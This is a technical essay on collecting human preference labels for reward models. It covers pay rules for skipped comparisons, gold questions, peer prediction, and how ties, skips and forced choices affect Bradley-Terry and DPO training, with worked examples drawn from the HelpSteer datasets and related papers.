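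The objection is strongest during data collection, when the requester can still rewrite a question, repeat it or let the annotator skip it. With only one answer per comparison, the requester can't use a model to tell whether a particular annotator would have answered differently the next day. But if there are repeated answers, a good noise model could give non-attitudes almost no weight, which is close to what Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. They leave open whether filtering or weighting answers in this way produces a better reward model.

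Screening people in advance looks unpromising because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. A requester would therefore have to find doubtful answers item by item. A skip option is one way to do that, but neither dataset includes a test of one, so we can't tell whether the annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would have skipped it if she could. Both datasets also recorded ratings of single items rather than choices between two responses.

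## How can skips be rewarded when no right answer is known?

A requester who pays 10 cents for a right answer and 7 cents for a skip has to know which answers are right, at least on the gold questions. When annotators choose between two poems or two greetings, he doesn't know which choice is right. He can restrict the gold questions to pairs that nearly everyone would judge the same way. Or he can pay annotators for agreeing with their own earlier answers or with one another, which requires no answer key.

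### A bonus for passing a test

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, start from a principal-agent model, which economists use for a buyer who can't see how hard the seller works. The company is the principal and the annotator is the agent. In one version of the model, she chooses a commitment level $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the share of comparisons she reads instead of flipping a coin. Her payoff is

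$$G(w) - E(\theta),$$

where $G(w)$ is what her pay $w$ is worth to her and $E(\theta)$ is the cost of her effort. She is risk-averse, and each increase in effort costs her more than the last. The company moves first by announcing a base payment, plus a bonus if her gold answers pass a statistical test of commitment. She then picks the effort level that suits her best.

Extra gold questions help the company less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because the worker adjusts her effort in response. A more precise test lets her work closer to the pass mark without much risk of failing. In a simple case from the paper's proof, each gold question yields a score that equals her effort on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and she passes if her mean score reaches a cutoff. If the bonus equals her marginal cost per unit of effort, then with 100 gold questions she works just hard enough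 to fail 4.8% of the time. With 400, the same effort would reduce her failure rate to 0.04%, but she does better by easing off until she fails 2.1% of the time.

### Which pairs can serve as gold

The model implies that gold pairs should have nearly certain answers and look like the other pairs. Pairs that divide people, like the goldfish poems, make poor gold, and annotators who can recognise gold will save their effort for it. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

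An existing reward model can identify candidates for gold pairs. If the model gives response A a probability $\hat p$ of beating B, the pair's certainty is $2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$. The most certain pairs become gold, ideally after experts have checked them. In a test on six preference datasets, the response the model rated higher matched the recorded winner in over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs on most datasets. However, the test left out comparisons that people called ties in one dataset and kept only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response in another, and the labels in a third came from GPT-4, not from people.

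They then tested gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Everyone got £1, and those who answered both gold questions correctly got another 50p. For half the annotators, the gold pairs looked like the rest. For the other half, the same two pairs included an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus."

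| Accuracy on the seven other pairs | Both gold answers right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Gold with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking gold separated careful from careless annotators by 11 percentage points, and instructed gold by 7. With 45 people in each half, scored on only seven questions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. One instructed question also told annotators to select a reply full of advice on hurting an ex through social media, though their general instructions were to pick the safer reply, so someone who read carefully and put safety first would have failed it.

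The experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because every annotator was offered it. It also doesn't cover skips, because everyone had to choose, or close pairs, because even the pairs that weren't gold had a fairly clear answer, with a model probability above 90%.

### Why close pairs escape the payment

Shah and Zhou's multiplicative rule needs gold items that annotators can't tell apart from the others. In preference data, this conflicts with the need for gold items to have answers that are certain, because an annotator who knows that gold pairs always have a clear winner can tell that a close pair isn't gold.

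If a worker knows that a pair isn't gold, her pay gives her no reason to judge it carefully or to skip it. Suppose a right answer on a gold pair earns 10 cents, a skip 7 and a wrong answer nothing, and she is 75% sure of her choice. If the pair has a one-in-ten chance of being gold, answering is worth 0.05 cents more than skipping. If the chance is one in a thousand, the difference is 0.0005 cents. If she is certain that the pair isn't gold, the difference is zero, and she loses no pay by answering at random.

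If the requester paid for skips on all pairs, she would skip every close one, even when she had a firm opinion.

Close pairs are too common to ignore. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the labelling of a large preference dataset, reports that even trained annotators consistently met pairs too ambiguous, subjective or context-dependent to choose between confidently.

Gold pairs can still reward workers for skipping when they lack the knowledge to judge. For example, two medical answers may look equally good to a layperson, although a doctor can see that one gives a dangerous dose. The layperson has a reason to skip the pair because it might be gold. A requester who wants honest skips should therefore include gold pairs whose winner is clear to an expert but not to everyone.

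This doesn't help with matters of taste. The requester could ask a large panel about some close pairs and treat "skip" as the right answer whenever the panel split evenly. But an annotator who strongly preferred one of the poems would then have to hide her preference to get paid.

### Agreeing with yourself

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the golden-question paper, compare expert checks with unmarked repeats. They calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge her commitment reasonably well, even if the expert knew how popular each response was. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could be half her output, and the company might as well have experts label the pairs.

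Repeats need far fewer checks. In their model, an annotator with commitment $\eta$ passes a single check with probability $(1+c\eta)/2$, where $c$ shows how much her effort affects the result. Each check then carries

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

units of Fisher information about her commitment. On a pair that splits people 60/40, an attentive annotator agrees with an expert drawn from the same population 52% of the time, so $c$ is 0.04. If she would repeat her own choice 99% of the time when attentive, $c$ is 0.98 for repeats. For someone who is attentive 80% of the time, one repeat is worth about 1,560 expert checks. If even attentive annotators repeat themselves only 80% of the time, it is still worth about 290.

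A linear contract pays in proportion to the number of checks passed, while the bonus contract pays all or nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks like $1/n$ under the best linear contract and like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the best bonus contract, where $n$ is the number of checks. When the number of checks is large, increasing it from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to a quarter with linear pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus. This advantage of linear pay comes entirely from risk aversion. If annotators cared only about average pay, a linear contract would lose nothing even with one check. The golden-question paper adds that the bonus gives the company clearer control over how much effort annotators choose.

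Neither model includes a skip option, but a requester could reward skips by repeating pairs. She could offer the annotator 7 cents for skipping a pair, 10 cents for an answer he repeats when the pair comes back, and nothing if he changes his mind. The one-question formula would then apply, using his confidence that he will choose the same way again instead of his confidence that he is right. He should skip when that confidence is below 70%. An annotator with unusual but settled tastes would lose nothing by answering honestly.

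Paying for consistent answers has a flaw, because people can be consistent without caring about the answer. The guarantees for repeats assume that a careless annotator flips a coin. If she always picks the longer response instead, she will repeat herself on every pair and collect 10 cents, so a skip payment below 10 cents gives her no reason to skip. Swapping the order of the responses would catch someone who always picks the first one, but not someone who goes by length. An honest annotator with no opinion could also adopt such a rule just for the pairs she would otherwise skip.

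### Agreeing with others

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score an annotator against other annotators' answers when no right answer is known. The simplest, output agreement, pays her if her answer matches a randomly chosen peer's.

*Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) shows that when people can opt out, a requester can set payments so that everyone below any chosen quality threshold opts out. The expected cost is no higher than if the requester could see each person's quality and pay as little as possible.

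Their idea carries over to a skip payment. Suppose each question has a hidden right answer, annotators' accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the requester wants only those above 70%. The people who stay are right 85% of the time on average. An annotator who is right 70% of the time then matches a random one of them with probability

$$0.7\times0.85 + 0.3\times0.15 = 0.64.$$

If a match pays 1, opting out should therefore pay 0.64, ignoring the effort of answering. The requester can set this payment without an answer key, but needs to know how accuracy varies in the crowd.

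This works less well when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the peers who answer a hard question are right only 60% of the time. An expert who is certain of the answer will match one of them 60% of the time, so she earns more by taking 0.64 for a skip. The requester then loses her answer on the kind of question where he most needs it. This problem shrinks if peers who would be guessing also skip, because the expert is then compared with better-informed people.

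### How minority judgements disappear

Paying annotators for agreeing with their peers has a worse effect when there is no hidden right answer. Suppose matching a peer's answer pays 1 and skipping pays 0.65. An annotator is sure that response A is better, but she expects only 40% of her peers to choose it and 60% to choose B. She earns 0.4 on average by reporting A, 0.6 by reporting B and 0.65 by skipping. She does best by skipping even though she is sure of her answer, because her expected pay depends on how popular she thinks that answer is.

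| Share of peers she expects to choose A | Reports A | Reports B | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | **0.80** | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.65** |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.65** |
| 20% | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.65 |

On a pair that splits people 60/40, everyone who knows about the split will skip. On an 80/20 pair, the majority will answer honestly and the minority will report the majority's choice, so the requester will see unanimous answers.

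Changing the skip payment does not solve this. An annotator whose answer is in the minority always earns more by reporting the popular answer than her own, so a larger skip payment can at most get her to skip instead of answering falsely. The requester is unlikely to notice, because the agreement rate among his annotators will be very high.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Output agreement also rewards annotators who don't look at the items. Suppose annotators flag offensive images, 90% of the images are clean, and an attentive annotator is right 90% of the time. Two attentive annotators agree on 82% of images. Someone who always says "clean" also agrees with an attentive annotator on 82%, and if everyone does this, they always agree. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) mentions this kind of collusion as a caveat to output agreement, and conjectures that it is much harder to rule out when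 the same workers keep coming back.

Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, subtract the agreement that two annotators would have reached anyway. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the shares of other items on which each of them says "clean", the score for one item is

$$\text{(1 if they match, otherwise 0)} - \big[\bar x\,\bar y + (1-\bar x)(1-\bar y)\big].$$

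If both annotators always say "clean", the bracket equals 1 and they score zero. Annotators who flip coins also score zero on average. Attentive annotators each say "clean" on 82% of images, so they would match on about 70% by chance alone, and their average score is about 0.12. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest reporting with full effort is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by behaving differently if everyone else reports honestly with full effort. No other equilibrium pays annotators more, and the rule needs only a few reports per item.

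The correction does not protect minority opinions. If the requester shuffles the order of responses, A and B each win about half the time across all pairs, so the bracketed term is 0.5 whatever an annotator reports. The annotator who expects 40% of peers to choose A now scores $-0.1$ on average for reporting A and $+0.1$ for reporting B.

Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this case by assuming that each item has a hidden true type and that everyone has at least a 50% chance of identifying it. They say that settings with no underlying truth are harder in this respect, because an honest annotator may well be in the minority.

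Shortcuts are a problem here as well. If everyone picks the longer response, they agree on every pair but would agree by chance on only half, so each scores 0.5, the highest average possible. Honest annotators who agreed 72.1% of the time, as in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, would score only about 0.22. The guarantee fails because the model covers only careless annotators who guess at random, not those who share an easy cue.

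*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies annotators who decide whether to put in the effort to form a high-quality impression of each item. Its conclusion is in the subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". A requester who can check some answers against the truth may do better to rely on those checks alone.

### Rules that allow for minority opinions

The original peer-prediction method, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, pays an annotator for how well her answer predicts a peer's answer. It relies on one person's opinion being evidence about what other people think. Someone who prefers A may still think most people prefer B, but her estimate of A's popularity will usually be higher than that of someone who prefers B.

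Suppose annotators who prefer A expect 40% of their peers to choose A, and those who prefer B expect 20% to choose A. A requester who knows this can treat a report of A as a prediction that 40% of peers will choose A, and a report of B as a prediction that 20% will. The requester then pays 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and a peer's choice, which counts as 1 for A and 0 for B.

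The requester can treat a skip in the same way. If undecided people expect 30% of those who answer to choose A, a skip becomes a prediction of 30%. The average payments are then:

| What she thinks | Reports A | Skips | Reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better (expects 40%) | **0.76** | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Undecided (expects 30%) | 0.78 | **0.79** | 0.78 |
| B is better (expects 20%) | 0.80 | 0.83 | **0.84** |

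Being honest earns the most in every row, even for the minority. A flat payment for skipping could not achieve this, because it would have to be at least 0.78 for undecided people to skip, but anything above 0.76 would make everyone who prefers A skip too.

The method's weakness is that the requester must know all three percentages for each pair before collecting any answers. Honesty earns only 0.01 more than the next-best choice, and if everyone blindly reports B, each still earns 0.96. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite earlier work which found that existing peer-prediction rules also reward blind agreement.

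*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* describes a rule from 2012 that needs less information. The rule divides the reward for a match by the share of people expected to give that answer, so matching on a rare answer earns more. If the requester expects 25% of people to choose A, the annotator who expects 40% earns $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$ on average for reporting A and $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$ for reporting B. But if the requester has only past data on shuffled pairs, he will expect 50% for each. She then earns 0.8 on average for reporting A and 1.2 for reporting B, so she again does better to hide her opinion.

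Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, each annotator gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose A when people on average predicted about 26%, A earns more than B despite being less popular. The truthfulness guarantee needs a very large number of answers to each question, far more than the three to five per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, a later version works with small groups, but it pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

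### Tests and newer rules

Researchers have tested some of these payments on people. Huang and Fu (2013) found that checking workers against one another improved accuracy more than checking them against gold questions. On Mechanical Turk, a rule that accounts for each answer's frequency corrected a bias in a counting task. But a count has a right answer, so these results don't show whether people would honestly report an unpopular preference.

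Most of the theory also assumes that annotators care only about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that requesters often prefer nonlinear payments, such as a bonus for reaching a cutoff score. An annotator whose honest score would probably fall just short of the cutoff may then have a better chance of earning the bonus with a dishonest strategy whose scores are lower on average but vary more.

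Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, that honest reporting gives annotators at least as good a chance of reaching every cutoff as any other strategy. They found that no existing peer-prediction rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions. Their own rule, enforced agreement, meets it when annotators have only two possible judgements to report. A skip option adds a third response, so the guarantee may not hold when annotators can skip.

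*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, not to paying people. It says the biggest barrier to using the method in practice is the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs, and proves that this assumption isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and diverse. A company with thousands of annotators might have such a pool, but training them all to follow the same guidelines will make their judgements less diverse.

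## What does a reward model learn from ties and skipped comparisons?

When an annotator prefers response A to response B, training raises A's score relative to B's. When she calls a tie or skips the comparison, developers can drop the comparison, count it as half a win for each response, or use a model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. These options produce different scores, and the right option depends on why she didn't pick a response.

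### What developers offer annotators

Two well-known early projects didn't make annotators pick a winner. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and video games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each clip and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, also counted a tie as half a win for each answer.

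Other projects forced a choice. Anthropic's 2022 eight-point scale had no midpoint. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's annotators had to pick a winner but could mark the choice as "negligibly better" or "unsure". For Llama 3 (2024), Meta trained only on pairs whose winner was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar responses (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

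Little information about current practice is public. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. Arena, a public website for comparing models, has a tie button, but the site's main purpose is to rank models.

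In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses and rate one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Annotators could still skip a task or mark "Neither response is valid". Together, these two options left fewer than 10% of pairs with fewer than three usable judgements.

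Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, used the same scale and gave annotators eleven reasons to flag a task and leave it unrated. Some concern skills the annotator may lack, such as reading code or another language. Most concern the content, including personal data, requests for unsafe material, and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The list does not include being unable to tell which response is better. If annotators follow these rules, a reward model trained on the dataset learns nothing directly about comparing medical advice, even where annotators were sure which response was better.

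Neither paper states what an annotator earns for a skipped task. Wang and colleagues describe pay only in general terms. Scale AI, which supplied most of the annotators, bases it on project, expertise and local living costs. Translated, which handled the multilingual part, ensures that active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage and pays them for all completed work. It is unclear whether a flagged task counts as completed work, so we can't tell if annotators had a financial reason to rate tasks they should have skipped.

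### Where the ties go when annotators must choose

Forcing annotators to choose turns ties into wins for one response or the other, and the reward model learns from whatever annotators used to break them. Under the guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. Suppose 30% of comparisons between a short and a long response are really ties, and the other 70% split evenly. Annotators who follow the rule will choose the short response 65% of the time, which gives it a score about 0.62 higher in a Bradley-Terry model. A developer who likes brevity may be happy with this, but the higher score comes from the guidelines, not the annotators' preferences.

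The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines are looser and let annotators break ties by length, language complexity or small typos.

Annotators may also break some ties by position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured what they read last. In a rough check using their figures, the second response won 55.6% of pairs with an overall verdict of "slightly better", but only 51.6% of those with a stronger verdict. If stronger models had supplied more of the second responses, those responses should have won more of the strong verdicts too, so it seems more likely that annotators broke near-ties in favour of the later response. If the order is random, this doesn't favour any particular response, but it adds noise and shrinks the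 reward gaps the model learns.

The argument for forcing a choice is that people may notice differences they would otherwise ignore. Annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that when two responses had the same rating, there was still a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. They take this as evidence that comparisons can separate responses more finely than ratings.

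But random answers could produce a similar figure. If each annotator randomly calls one response or the other slightly better, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time. With four, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most, so random answers from four or five people would often look like a consistent preference. Annotators who all followed the rule about shorter responses would look consistent too.

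### Pairs that divide annotators

The HelpSteer datasets contain pairs labelled "A = B", although no annotator could choose that answer. Annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and the label is the average of the three judgements that agree most, rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, two judgements of −1 and one of 1 average −1/3, which rounds to zero. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of 9,125 pairs were labelled zero. Wang and colleagues left these out of training because the preference was uncertain, leaving 7,118 pairs. They had already removed pairs on which the three judgements were more than two points apart.

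Together, these filters mean that the reward model trains only on pairs where all three remaining judgements favour the same response. If the three judgements favour different responses but are no more than two points apart, they must all be "slightly better", so their average always rounds to zero and the pair is dropped.

If each annotator has a 2/3 chance of preferring A on a certain kind of pair, A's true lead is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With exactly three annotators, all three prefer A in 8 cases out of 27 and all three prefer B in 1. Among the pairs that survive the filter, A therefore wins 8/9 of the time, which implies a lead of 2.08. The filter triples every lead in this way, because requiring three independent votes to agree cubes the odds.

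Tripling all the gaps between scores doesn't change the ranking of responses. It would affect an assistant trained on those scores, but developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, and tripling that penalty would cancel the effect. A filter that exaggerated some gaps and shrank others would be harder to correct.

The share of pairs rated near zero also varies by project. In HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences cluster around zero in the multilingual part but peak near −2 and 2 in the other parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements than those at Translated, which labelled the multilingual part, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The choice of company can't be the whole explanation, because preferences also cluster around zero in HelpSteer2-Preference, which Scale AI collected.

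Researchers can use strength ratings to give close calls less weight without dropping them. Wang and colleagues multiplied the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, from 91.5 to 92.7, and from 92.7 to 93.7 when they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The gains are small, and they later argued that RewardBench was nearly saturated and contained artefacts that could bias the results.

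### Two models of a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties decades ago. Chen and colleagues set out the two best-known versions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). Both give each response a strength $\lambda$, which is $e$ raised to its score. In the Rao-Kupper model,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}.$$

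In the Davidson model,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu_D\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}.$$

The parameters $\nu$ and $\nu_D$ control how common ties are. With $\nu=1$ or $\nu_D=0$ there are none, and both models reduce to Bradley-Terry.

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't notice very small differences. In their model, she perceives the gap between the responses with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, $\ln\nu$. Davidson instead required the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's to equal the ratio of their strengths, whether or not ties are allowed. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

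Suppose A is twice as strong as B. Without ties, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 66.7% chance of winning. The table uses $\nu=2$ for Rao-Kupper and about 0.45 for $\nu_D$, so that 30% of comparisons are ties in each model.

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| B wins | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Tie | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| A's share after dropping ties | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| A's share if each tie is half a win for both | 65.0% | 61.7% |

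If the Davidson model is right, developers can drop ties and still get the true 66.7%. If Rao-Kupper is right, dropping ties exaggerates the gap, because judges call a tie when they perceive only a small difference, and these close calls include a larger share of B's potential wins than of A's. Counting ties as half-wins makes the gap too small under both models. A forced choice has the same effect on average if annotators flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie.

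Under Rao-Kupper, an annotator who has to choose could pick whichever response seems slightly better to her instead of flipping a coin, even if the difference is below her threshold. A then wins about 56% of the would-be ties and 66.7% of all comparisons, so forced choice gives the correct gap. The gap is too small if annotators answer at random.

The kidney survey allows a rough comparison of the two models using real people's choices. The more popular patient got 5.0 times as many votes as the other when people had to choose, and 7.9 times as many when they could flip a coin instead, not counting the flips. Davidson's model predicts no change in this ratio. Rao-Kupper predicts an increase, but the value of $\nu$ that fits this increase implies that people would flip the coin 19% of the time, and they flipped it 30% of the time. The survey pools 15 questions, and some people may have flipped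 because it seemed fair, so neither model should fit exactly.

Dropping ties causes limited error even under Rao-Kupper. With $\nu=2$, it raises A's lead from 0.69 to 0.92 (32%) when A is twice as strong, and from 2.30 to 2.86 (24%) when A is ten times as strong. Most of the error is a general stretching of the scores, which developers can offset in the same way as the tripling above.

### Skips that are not ties

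People may fail to choose because they can't judge the responses, but the models above assume it is because the responses are close. Suppose 100 annotators compare a correct program with a faulty one. Forty can read the code, and 36 of them choose the correct program. The other 60 can't judge. If those 60 skip and the developer drops their skips, the correct program wins 90% of the remaining comparisons, for a lead of 2.20. If the 60 have to guess, or if the developer counts each skip as half a win for each program, the correct program wins 66% and its lead falls to 0.66. Dropping the skips is best here because they carry no information about which program is better.

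A tie model doesn't fix the problem if the developer records the skips as ties. With $\nu_D=1$, the value Chen and colleagues use, the Davidson model fits these 100 responses best with a lead of 1.33. It treats the 60 skips as evidence that the two programs are similar in quality, but the skips show only that most annotators can't read code.

Dropping skips can also create a gap between two equally popular replies if people find one answer harder to give, like the annotators who didn't want to call comments abusive. With the same skip rates of 40% and 10%, a reward model would give the reply whose supporters skip less a lead of 0.41. Neither tie model can correct this, because both treat a non-choice as a sign that the replies are close and can't represent reluctance to vote for one of them.

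People may also skip because both responses are bad. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, includes a simulated annotator that does this. It compares two clips of a robot's behaviour and is given the true reward of each. It skips if both rewards are below a threshold, and marks a tie if they are nearly equal. With a threshold of 10, it would skip a pair with rewards of 2 and 8, although the second clip is clearly better. A reward model trained on its answers gets little direct information about which failures are worse. This matters most early in training, when a robot fails most of the time.

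The "Neither response is valid" option can have a similar effect in the HelpSteer datasets. Wang and colleagues reserve it for responses so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, and tell annotators to choose normally if both responses merely have room for improvement. This instruction keeps more comparisons between mediocre responses in the data. But a reward model sometimes has to score very bad responses, and it will have to extrapolate their order from comparisons between better ones.

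### Training on near-identical translations

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep ties. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The assistant's own probabilities supply the scores. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, the score of a response is

$$\beta \ln\frac{\text{its probability under the trained model}}{\text{its probability under the starting model}},$$

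where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its starting point. Ordinary DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Chen and colleagues replaced it with Rao-Kupper or Davidson, choosing the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

A recorded win pushes the scores of two responses apart, while a recorded tie pulls them together unless they are already equal. If one response leads by 2 and the label is a tie, the pull is 0.67 under the Rao-Kupper formula and 0.23 under the Davidson formula. It is 0.38 in the Bradley-Terry model when the tie is counted as half a win for each response.

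Chen and colleagues used automatic scores, not human judgments, to decide which pairs counted as ties. Their main experiments were on translation, from Chinese and from French into English. A model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a "clear" pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. A third experiment used pairs of summaries, and people had already chosen a winner for every pair. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues treated the pair whose two summaries a DPO model scored closest together as tied.

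This design compares the three practices fairly directly. Training on clear pairs alone amounts to dropping ties, and adding the tied pairs with their nominal winners amounts to forcing a choice. Forcing a choice did worse than dropping ties in all three tasks. The versions that modelled ties did about as well as dropping them but stayed closer to the starting model. For the same amount of drift from that model, they performed better.

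Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones, using 3,980 new pairs of each kind. The table gives the results for $\beta=0.1$, where the models did best. The first three rows use the Rao-Kupper formula to classify pairs, and the last uses Davidson's.

| How the model was trained | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread of score gaps on tied pairs (standard deviation) |
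|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ties given a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Ties modelled, Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |
| Ties modelled, Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 2.0 |

The last column shows the risk of dropping ties. A gap of 13 means that the model gives one response a probability of almost 1 of being better, and models trained only on clear pairs often produced gaps this large for translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores. Their training data had no examples of different translations that should score similarly. Keeping the ties helped to correct this even when their winners were arbitrary, because a model trained on many near-ties with unpredictable winners learns to give such pairs closer scores.

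The advantage of modelling ties may be smaller in practice. Tied pairs made up half the translation data, and each clear pair consisted of the best and worst of 32 translations, so the test left out the moderately close pairs that annotators often see. Most importantly, BLEURT both defined the ties and judged the finished translations, so the tied pairs were close by the same measure used to judge the results. Ties from people could include pairs that they found confusing or didn't bother to read.

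### What happens if annotators break ties at random

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out how much a forced choice shrinks the learned gap. They assume that the Rao-Kupper model is right and that annotators who see a tie pick a winner at random. If the true gap between two scores is $d$, a Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices learns

$$\hat d = d + \ln\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}.$$

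The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned gap is too small. When one response is twice as strong as the other and $\nu=2$, the learned gap is 0.62, which corresponds to the 65% in the earlier table, while the true gap is 0.69. With $\nu=5$, the learned gap is only 0.39. The error never exceeds $\ln\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.96 for $\nu=5$.

They checked this by simulation, with an invented reward function and choices generated from the Rao-Kupper model. A reward model that allowed for ties estimated the gaps more accurately, by 0.02 to 0.04 points on average. Since the simulated annotators followed the model exactly, the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The HelpSteer guidelines give a reason to doubt one of those assumptions, because annotators who break ties by length aren't choosing at random.

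Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for existing forced-choice data. During training, they use the formula to calculate the error that the current gap between two scores would contain, subtract it, and put the result into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. As described, this seems to increase the error. In the example with $\nu=2$, annotators' choices imply a gap of 0.62. Training stops when the *adjusted* gap reaches 0.62, but the adjustment makes gaps larger, so the model's own gap is only about 0.55. This is further from the true 0.69 than the 0.62 it would learn without the correction.

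Liu and colleagues still reported positive results. On Anthropic's public dataset of over 160,000 comparisons, a very small model trained with DPO agreed with the recorded winner 53.3% of the time without the correction and 60.4% with $\nu=5$. All four accuracies in this test are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of only 240 pairs, so chance could explain much of the difference. With a larger model, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version's responses 55.8% and 53.7% of the time, excluding comparisons they called ties.

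A value of 5 for $\nu$ is also hard to reconcile with the data. At that value, two equally good responses would tie two-thirds of the time, and a response 20 times as strong as its rival would still tie with it 19% of the time. But when Liu and colleagues asked two language models, Llama and Qwen, whether the responses in each pair were equally good, Llama judged 847 pairs to be ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2.2% of the dataset. The correction may have helped for a reason unrelated to ties, perhaps by changing how strongly training pushed scores apart.

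In a final experiment, they used these machine-labelled ties to compare ordinary DPO with a version based on the Rao-Kupper model. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data grew, and did best when all the pairs were ties.

That last result probably shows that training on arbitrary winners made the model worse than leaving it alone. DPO normally starts with the trained model identical to the starting model, so every score gap is zero. Training on a tie doesn't change a score gap that is already zero, so a model trained only on ties should stay the same. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, learned from the recorded winners of pairs that a language model had rated equal. The experiment doesn't show that the other version learned anything from the ties, and dropping them would have prevented the harm to ordinary DPO just as well.

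### The missing comparison

Neither paper used ties declared by people. Liu and colleagues call this their main limitation and say such datasets are scarce and expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues say that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties, and suggest that forcing people to pick winners may itself have made preference data look more like what the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

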